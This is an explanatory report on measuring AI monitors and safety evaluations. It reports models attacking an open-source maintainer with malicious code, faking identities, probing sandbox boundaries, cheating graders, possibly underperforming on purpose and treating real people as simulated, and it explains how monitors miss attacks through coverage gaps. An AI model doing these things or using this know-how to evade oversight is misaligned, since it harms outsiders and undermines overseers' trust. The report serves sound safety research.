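The models themselves are a third connection. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, and the monitors are now the main oversight of agents that work inside AI companies. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods, so they may also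 share blind spots. Using another company's model might help, but a developer may be reluctant to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitors, for example that they cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Apollo would be one of the evaluators and so has an interest in the idea, but the claims are sensible ones to test whoever does it. Coverage especially is easy to take for granted. Anthropic had invested heavily in security and monitoring by July, and the incidents happened in the part of its work that these efforts had left out.

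A developer has to test its layers together to learn how far they fail together. Checking each monitor separately against old transcripts measures how well each one performs, but can't show what happens when an alert arrives at night, the reviewer assumes the sandbox is sealed, and the command to stop the agent doesn't work. OpenAI tests its monitoring on simulated attacks and recorded incidents, and audits current internal traffic. The simulated attacks matter most for testing layers together because they can combine failures that have so far occurred only separately.

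## How detection rates, false alarms and rare events are measured

When a developer tests a monitor on simulated attacks, it learns what share of them the monitor catches. The developer also needs to know how often the monitor flags honest work and how rare real attacks are. If attacks are rare enough, most of the monitor's alarms will be false, even if it does well in tests.

### Three error rates

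Three fractions describe how well a monitor does:

- detection rate = harmful actions flagged ÷ all harmful actions
- false alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions
- precision = harmful actions flagged ÷ all actions flagged

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions in a month, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 9 ÷ 10,009, which is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

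Overall accuracy hides this problem. The monitor classifies 99% of the actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 99.999% right.

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on how common harm is. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and h the harmful share of all actions, then precision = dh ÷ (dh + f(1 − h)). In a control evaluation, testers make harm common by telling the agent to attack. With 500 harmful actions and 500 harmless ones, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would raise 450 true alarms and five false ones, a precision of about 99%. Its precision would be much lower in daily work, where harmful actions are rare. The detection and false alarm rates change less between testing and daily work, provided the test actions resemble the real ones.

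### Reviewers' time and lost work

If each flag takes five minutes to check, the month's flags take 834 hours, the full-time work of about five people. Better detection would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would add one true alarm to the 10,000 false ones. A lower false alarm rate makes a much larger difference:

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
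|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 9 hours |

Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but the monitor usually misses more attacks. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

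Live monitors also interrupt useful work. If the monitor blocks every action it flags, it stops about 10,000 legitimate actions a month. That is only 1% of the total, but most jobs take many actions. If false alarms were independent, a job of 100 harmless actions would have a 63% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Real false alarms probably cluster, because a monitor that wrongly flags a routine command is likely to flag it every time. Jobs that use such commands would then be interrupted constantly, while other jobs would run without interruption.

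Error rates can also be calculated over different units, such as transcripts or messages. After its July incident, UK AISI began searching its archive for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those transcripts would give reviewers about 400 to read, while one that wrongly flagged 1% of the messages would raise about 40,000 false alarms.

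A monitor that flags half the actions in a long attack has in practice caught the attack, because one flag is enough to make a reviewer look. Anthropic found that the offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident had flagged about 1% of the model's actions. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag honest work just as often, so the attack would not have stood out. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A monitor's detection rate therefore depends on which parts of the record it is given.

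### What Anthropic's searches could miss

The events were much rarer in Anthropic's search for past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the second stage of that search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents covering seven runs. That is about one run per 1.3 million transcripts reviewed and one per 69 million transcripts overall.

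With events this rare, the second stage needs a very low false alarm rate. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 to read, some of them very long. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have left about 920.

Each stage can also miss real cases. If the first stage catches 90% of incidents and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the two together catch 81%. Anthropic's search found all four known incidents again, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a search that caught half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

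Anthropic's earlier search, in July, missed the January incident for a different reason. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, but the search never covered the run with the January incident. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent do the search, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from other machines with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts only while assembling material for METR.

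This was a failure of coverage, and a better monitor would not have fixed it. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the incidents in the transcripts it reads, but reads only 80% of the relevant transcripts. If incidents are equally common in the unread transcripts, it detects 72% of all incidents. A test on only the transcripts it read would still give a detection rate of 90%. To find the unread transcripts, someone has to compare the list of searched transcripts with a separate list of everything that ran.

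The two searches also give very different rates. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Anthropic had widened the search to include training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, where a model presumably had less opportunity to attack an outsider, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models behaved better. Neither figure estimates how often a model attacks outsiders when it can.

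### Uncertainty in the UK institute's counts

UK AISI's July test comes closer to such an estimate because the internet was open in every run. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. That count would vary by chance if AISI repeated the test. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the observed rate. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

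The Wilson interval works well for small counts. For n runs and an observed share p, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for rare events. For GPT-5.6 Sol's one affected run in 35, it gives a lower limit below zero. For a model with no events, it gives a range of zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. The Wilson intervals for the July test are:

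| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The combined rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model had and does not describe any particular model. It would probably have been higher if UK AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

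The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap slightly, but the two models could still differ. If they had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. There is much less evidence on the other five models, which averaged only about nine runs each. A model with a true rate of 21% would take no unsanctioned action in nine runs about 12% of the time.

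### Linked runs

These calculations assume that the runs were independent, meaning that events in one did not affect the chances in another. The runs in UK AISI's test were not independent, because later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. A single early event may therefore account for several of the ten runs. AISI reports that the 19 unsanctioned actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity.

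Linked runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones, just as copying the result of one coin toss ten times does not amount to ten tosses. A standard correction replaces the number of runs, n, with an effective number:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here the runs come in groups of m, and r measures how similar the results within a group are, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, Anthropic measured biased reasoning by running each model five times on each of 12 simulated scenarios, or 60 runs per model. If the five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the 60 runs would be equivalent to only 12 independent runs. If r were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 20.

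The UK institute's counts alone are not enough to calculate r. If Mythos 5's 43 runs carried only as much information as 20 independent runs, the interval around its 21% would widen from 11–35% to about 9–43%. This correction assumes that similar runs fall into separate groups, but an account left open by one agent could affect any later run.

Replays of a single transcript have the same weakness. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers just after dangerous actions and in 17% after other actions. Anthropic regards this difference as weak evidence that the model was rationalising. It notes that more answers about the same actions would add little precision, because those answers are highly correlated. Answers about new actions would help more, but one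 transcript contains a limited number of dangerous actions.

### When a test finds nothing

The true rate of an event can be above zero even if it never occurs in a test. If the true rate is q, the chance of no events in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs would therefore have a 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing a 150-run test. Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians treat 2% as the 95% upper limit. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher figure, 2.5%, because it allows for error in both directions.

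A rate of 2% could be serious for an agent in daily use, since it would mean about 200 events in 10,000 runs. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 independent runs without an event. At $10 a run, the average in UK AISI's tests with large token budgets, this would cost about $300,000 for one model in one setting.

The same arithmetic limits what a spot check could add to Anthropic's large search. Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside, and found no incidents. The upper limit on the incident rate would be one in 1,000, so up to about 470,000 of those transcripts could still contain incidents. Planting transcripts of known violations and counting how many the search finds would be a better test of its detection rate, but people can only plant the kinds of failure they have already thought of.

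Several recent tests have found no cases of the behaviour they were looking for. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with error bars from roughly 26% to 52%. If those are 95% limits, they imply about 50 runs. With 50 runs each, the production models could still have true rates of up to about 6%. The cheating model's attacks make the production models' results more informative, because they show that the test can provoke an attack and that the grader can recognise one. UK AISI's early tests for research sabotage lacked this check because they had no confirmed case.

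A result of zero also depends on what the testers count. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on simulated hacking challenges based on 100 scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. On that measure alone, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, which Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 went no further, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

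When rates are close to zero, the grader's mistakes can also distort them. An AI grader that wrongly flags three harmless runs in 1,000 will produce a rate of 0.3% even if no model did anything wrong. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to study its incidents, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. A grader that is somewhat too strict will inflate both sides of a comparison, often by similar amounts, but its false flags can account for all of a very low rate. Because so few runs are flagged, people can usually read all of them to check for mistakes.

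## Whether conduct in a test predicts conduct outside it

A rate measured over thousands of runs describes only what a model did in the test. The model may act differently in daily work, and a larger sample will not reveal this. The problem is worst for alignment evaluations, because a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

### What a model may recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. The prompt in a hacking exercise usually makes the test clear by describing a capture-the-flag task. The model may or may not realize that the testers are assessing its conduct as well as its skill. It may also suspect that the websites and people it encounters are simulated.

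A test may understate how often an agent would misbehave in real work if the agent holds back because it suspects the testers are examining its conduct. The test may overstate this rate if the agent attacks more freely because it suspects nobody real can get hurt. If both suspicions are common, evaluators may not know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, or ask the model afterwards what the test was for. The two methods can give very different results. In the simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues gave to eight models, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it about the purpose of the test, 45% of its answers named alignment as at least part of it. This suggests that the model could often recognise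 the test without having written anything about it. But the question may have prompted a thought that played no part in the run, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how often the model was silently aware of the test.

A model's answers can also depend on who it is told will read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at points in the transcript of its PyPI incident, 13% of the answers acknowledged possible harm. That rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and it concerns the model's reports rather than its actions, but alignment evaluations often rely on such reports. UK AISI cites growing evaluation awareness as one reason to interpret its April results on research sabotage cautiously, including the finding that no model sabotaged research unprompted.

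### Why control evaluations are less exposed

In a control evaluation, the testers assign the model the role of attacker, so recognising the test gives it no particular reason to behave well. Even if an agent knows that a test's customer records are invented, its attempt to open them can still show whether its account has permission to do so.

A model assigned to play the attacker may perform below its ability. Safety training may make it refuse, as GPT-5.4 did in more than half of its self-replication runs. Testers can see a refusal and exclude it, but an attempt made without full effort is harder to detect because it looks much like a failure from lack of ability.

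A misaligned model might also have a reason to attack badly during the test, since the company may then conclude that its safeguards are adequate and give the model more access. As of December 2025, UK AISI had not seen a model underperform without being prompted to, but that finding is a year old, and a test could miss deliberate underperformance by a skilled model.

Testers can compare a model's performance as the attacker in a control evaluation with its results on a cyber range without safeguards. If the model crosses a hardened network in one test but fails a simple step in the other that no safeguard blocked, they have reason to suspect that it underperformed. The comparison won't help if the model underperforms in both.

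Engineers who know that a drill is under way will probably read alerts more carefully than usual, and an AI monitor could also behave differently if the transcript looks like a test. Assigning the attack removes the most obvious effect of evaluation awareness on the attacker, but the test still has to resemble daily work for the engineers and the monitor.

### Anthropic's three simulations

After its incidents, Anthropic built three scenarios to test how readily its models would repeat the behaviour. An AI auditor ran each scenario, simulating the websites, the people and the output of the model's commands, so the models could not affect any real system.

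The first scenario was a faulty capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

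The second scenario gave the models ordinary software engineering, data or server administration tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results are more relevant to a company's maintenance agent than the hacking results are, because nobody had told the models to attack anything.

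The third was the simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. The task had no honest solution, and the model could find notes from other agents about how to carry out the attack. None of the production models attacked, but the version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs.

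Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs of one impossible hacking task but never attacked Hugging Face in another. An evaluator who used only the third scenario would have found nothing wrong with the model.

The following table sets Anthropic's first two results beside the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues:

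| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not reported |
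| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures, but not better than every older model. Both had higher rates than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the hacking scenario, so much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing them with an unusually bad predecessor. The sandbox results support a longer trend of improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures.

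The rates also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's hacking runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of about 300 runs in the UK test. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and the two organisations used different scenarios. A company therefore cannot assume that either rate would hold on its own network.

### Reservations about the simulated rates

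Anthropic warns against reading its percentages as forecasts. The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic doesn't know how often real use involves the conditions that led to harm, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation. Because the results depend on details of how the auditor works, Anthropic also doubts that they rank its models precisely.

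The models were right that the hacking scenario was simulated, which is the most awkward caveat to its results. In every run in which a model did severe harm, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of these runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In its other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when their reasoning described the environment as a simulation. The auditor may have revealed that the scenario was artificial, for example through messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them.

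It would be reassuring if models attacked only things that they had correctly identified as fake. But Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation too. The risk outside a test then depends on how often a model makes that mistake as well as on what it does afterwards. If s is the share of real tasks that a model takes for simulations, a the rate of harm when it does, and b the rate of harm when it does not, then:

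rate of harm in real tasks = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A model that never does harm when it believes a task is real can still do real harm if it mistakes a real task for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model's output showed simulation awareness 0.76% of the time in real internal work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mistakes 0.76% of real tasks for simulations, does harm in 30% of those, and does none in the rest. It would then do harm in about 0.23% of real tasks, or one in 440. The true figure would presumably be far lower, because few ordinary tasks offer both an obstacle and a harmful way around it.

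Training may encourage models to mistake real systems for simulations. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulated, its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. The model was right about this in training, and the habit did no damage there.

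For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning identifies the simulation. That seems right for deciding what to investigate, but the rate of misconduct in simulations is still not an estimate of the rate outside them.

### What changed when the target was a real person

Replays avoid part of this problem because they start from a real run. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on the open-source maintainer in UK AISI's July test and cut it off just before the model submitted its malicious code. In long runs, a summary periodically replaces the older history. The researchers edited this summary to read as if the model had already learned certain facts, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns against simulated websites.

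The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers tested nine levels, from no edits to 16, and ran each model 25 times at each level. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

The added facts changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. Continuing the attack here includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action against the maintainer.

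The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs. This is a poor result for such a plain instruction, although testers would normally put a limit on scope in the main prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Still, the instruction prevented attacks in the other 22 runs, which 16 statements of fact had failed to do. Anthropic had found something similar with Opus 4.7, which ignored added evidence that its target was an established business but mostly held back when a notice forbade access.

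Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

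The gap may arise because models often did not consider real harm unless asked. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Interviewing a model about its values would miss this, because a model can give the right answer when asked and still not consider harm during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to such tasks, but they lack the information about training needed to test this.

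Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident, adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A single unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

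Timing may partly explain why one line worked in Anthropic's replays when 16 edits failed in UK AISI's. Anthropic added the line to the latest output the model had read, before it had done any serious harm, whereas UK AISI edited a summary of an attack that was already well advanced. Anthropic had also found that reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns.

A general weakness of replays is that the model inherits a history of harmful actions, and its tendency to continue them may be much stronger than its tendency to start them. When researchers replay a transcript with a different model, the history also includes choices that model might never have made. Simulated tool output makes replays more artificial still, and UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognised the simulation too often.

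### The dispute over newer models

UK AISI and Anthropic published their studies of the July test on the same day in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

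Anthropic had set out much of the case for training in September. It tested for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, with an AI grader scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 4 for Mythos 5 and 1 for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5's score had fallen from 5 early in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, to 1 by the middle. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time, so it could not have tuned its training to this test.

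It also ran something closer to an experiment, comparing two ways of finishing the training of the same half-trained version of Mythos 5. The half-trained version had a median score of 6, the released model scored 4, and a version that received more exercises in respecting limits and accepting failure scored 2. Because both finished versions had the same starting point, this is good evidence that the exercises changed how the model behaved on the test.

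Replays with newer models also support the same side, but the results are more mixed. Anthropic put each model at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. In replays of the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back at the decisive point, and did worse than Mythos 5. These replays covered only a single turn.

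UK AISI's doubts come from its 100 simulated scenarios, where the newer Anthropic models wrote about possibly being in an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5 did, and more often identified the test's purpose when asked. In the replays of the original attack, Opus 5.5's reasoning also showed more of this awareness, and a model that voiced it generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to training, though they do not rule out that it made a difference.

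Anthropic's experiment shows that training can reduce bad behaviour in a simulation, but not why it does so. Exercises that reward a model for stopping at an impossible task might teach it caution. They might also teach it that an impossible task is probably a test of caution, and either lesson would lower its score for bad behaviour.

Evaluators could compare a model's attack rate in runs where its reasoning mentions an alignment test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. A low rate in runs without any mention would be evidence of genuine improvement. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in 2% of runs but recognised it in 45% of its answers, and a newer model might recognise the test in most of the runs where it doesn't mention one.

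In Anthropic's hacking scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions even when they did reach that conclusion. This suggests that the newer models were not simply better at spotting artificial surroundings, which counts against the simplest version of the awareness explanation. The finding is compatible with UK AISI's results, because suspecting that a website is simulated is different from suspecting an alignment test.

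The improvement is also limited to one developer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors in pre-release testing. In the larger comparison, GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on a real network, but the attacks were still outside the scope of its task.

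Evidence from real systems would best settle the matter, but it is scarce. In the July test, which used the real internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in a larger share of its runs than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models ranked in the same order in the later simulations. This is mildly encouraging for simulations, though the researchers modelled them on the incident and the comparison covers only two models. In August, UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Nobody can responsibly give the newer models open internet access to see whether they have improved, so the institute's more cautious reading is safer for now.

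### Cheating on cyber tasks

Evaluation awareness mainly distorts estimates of what a model is inclined to do, while cheating distorts estimates of what it can do. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. A scoring program that checks only for the correct flag will give full marks to a run that reached it by cheating.

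The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a study of cheating in its own evaluations in late 2025. An AI tool searched old transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

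The first kind occurred in Cybench, whose puzzles have published solutions. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer online and one in which o3 did. In another case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. The second kind occurred in CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw to produce a specified effect on a server. Several models produced the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by overloading it.

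Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, but none guessed correctly. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

UK AISI's study of July 2026 found more. The Next Web gives its results for five models, each with 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
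|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance if the runs were independent, but the three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they acknowledged it less than half the time. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, adds that reading the models' written reasoning also missed some cases. UK AISI does not treat cheating as proof of a humanlike intention to deceive, and thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

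One of UK AISI's cases resembles the later incidents. A configuration error had made a task impossible, but the model kept trying. It eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The institute found no damage or leak of information.

A third study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found a far higher rate of cheating among 22 models tested on 23 cyber tasks for dreadnode. When the models were not warned against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% rate with CAISI's results, in which he says 0.3% of Cybench logs showed cheating.

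These numbers measure different things. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of logs, most of them from older models. The UK rates are shares of runs and count failed attempts to cheat, while the 37.1% is a share of successes only. A model that cheats in 10% of runs and succeeds in 30% could have cheated in anywhere from none to a third of its successes. The studies also used different tasks and models, so they don't show by themselves how fast cheating has grown.

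Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis first added an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, then a stricter one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. The stricter prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the prompts. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Cutting off internet access would stop the web searches, but models could still find a flag left in the wrong file.

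When a model succeeds by using a shortcut, such as looking up the answer, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved the task without the shortcut. To correct the capability score, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

Cheating can distort the results of a control evaluation. If the agent finds the flag in a misplaced configuration file, the safeguards will appear to have failed even though the agent never had to get past them. If it cheats on its legitimate main task, the safeguards will appear to preserve more useful work than they do. Some unintended routes are valid findings, however. If the company's real network has the same misplaced file, the agent has found the kind of weakness the test was meant to find.

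It is less certain whether a model that cheats on a test is also more likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to find out how a scorer worked, and the only model that attacked in Anthropic's simulation was the one Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring. Both cases suggest that a habit of cheating can extend to worse conduct. But the published rates of cheating and of attacks do not correspond closely. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about equally often in UK AISI's study, but in the simulated attacks GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs.

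In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds, capability scores should become easier to trust. But as with the simulated attacks, it is unclear whether the models' conduct has improved, because a model may have learned not to cheat or may have learned when someone is likely to check.

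## How the results enter decisions about AI systems

A company has to decide how much access to give a model even when the test results are uncertain. A detection rate or an attack rate isn't enough to decide this without an argument that connects the rate to the harm the company fears. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed examples of such arguments.

In a trial risk report in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models that Anthropic had in use that summer. They judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe very low, though not negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models, and committed to publishing risk reports.

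### The argument about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would cause harm on its own initiative. It concentrates on the model's work inside Anthropic, where staff used it heavily for programming and for generating data. The company was mainly concerned about actions that could make a later catastrophe, caused by more powerful AI, much more likely. Such harm requires both an attempt and a success:

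chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Anthropic did not put numbers on either term. It judged the chance of an attempt from evidence about the model's alignment, and the chance of success from evidence about monitoring and security. It then considered six kinds of harm and rated how much each safeguard or piece of evidence reduced the risk:

| Harm considered | Evidence that the model would not try | Monitoring |
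|---|---|---|
| Doing slightly poor work on safety research, very often | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying model weights out of the company and running them elsewhere | Moderate | Weak |
| Running a copy of itself inside the company with fewer safeguards | Weak | Weak |

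Other factors, such as staff checking the model's work, were also rated "moderate" at best. Anthropic still concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". But these defences are not independent, because they all rely on the assumption that the model is bad at keeping secrets.

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might manage all the tasks needed to cause these harms if nobody monitored it and it could try again after failing, so it did not argue that the model lacked the skills. The capability evidence is therefore mostly about secrecy. In one test, models were given secret side tasks to complete without being detected. When they wrote out long reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The model also could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic thought it unlikely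 that the model had underperformed on purpose, but could not rule it out.

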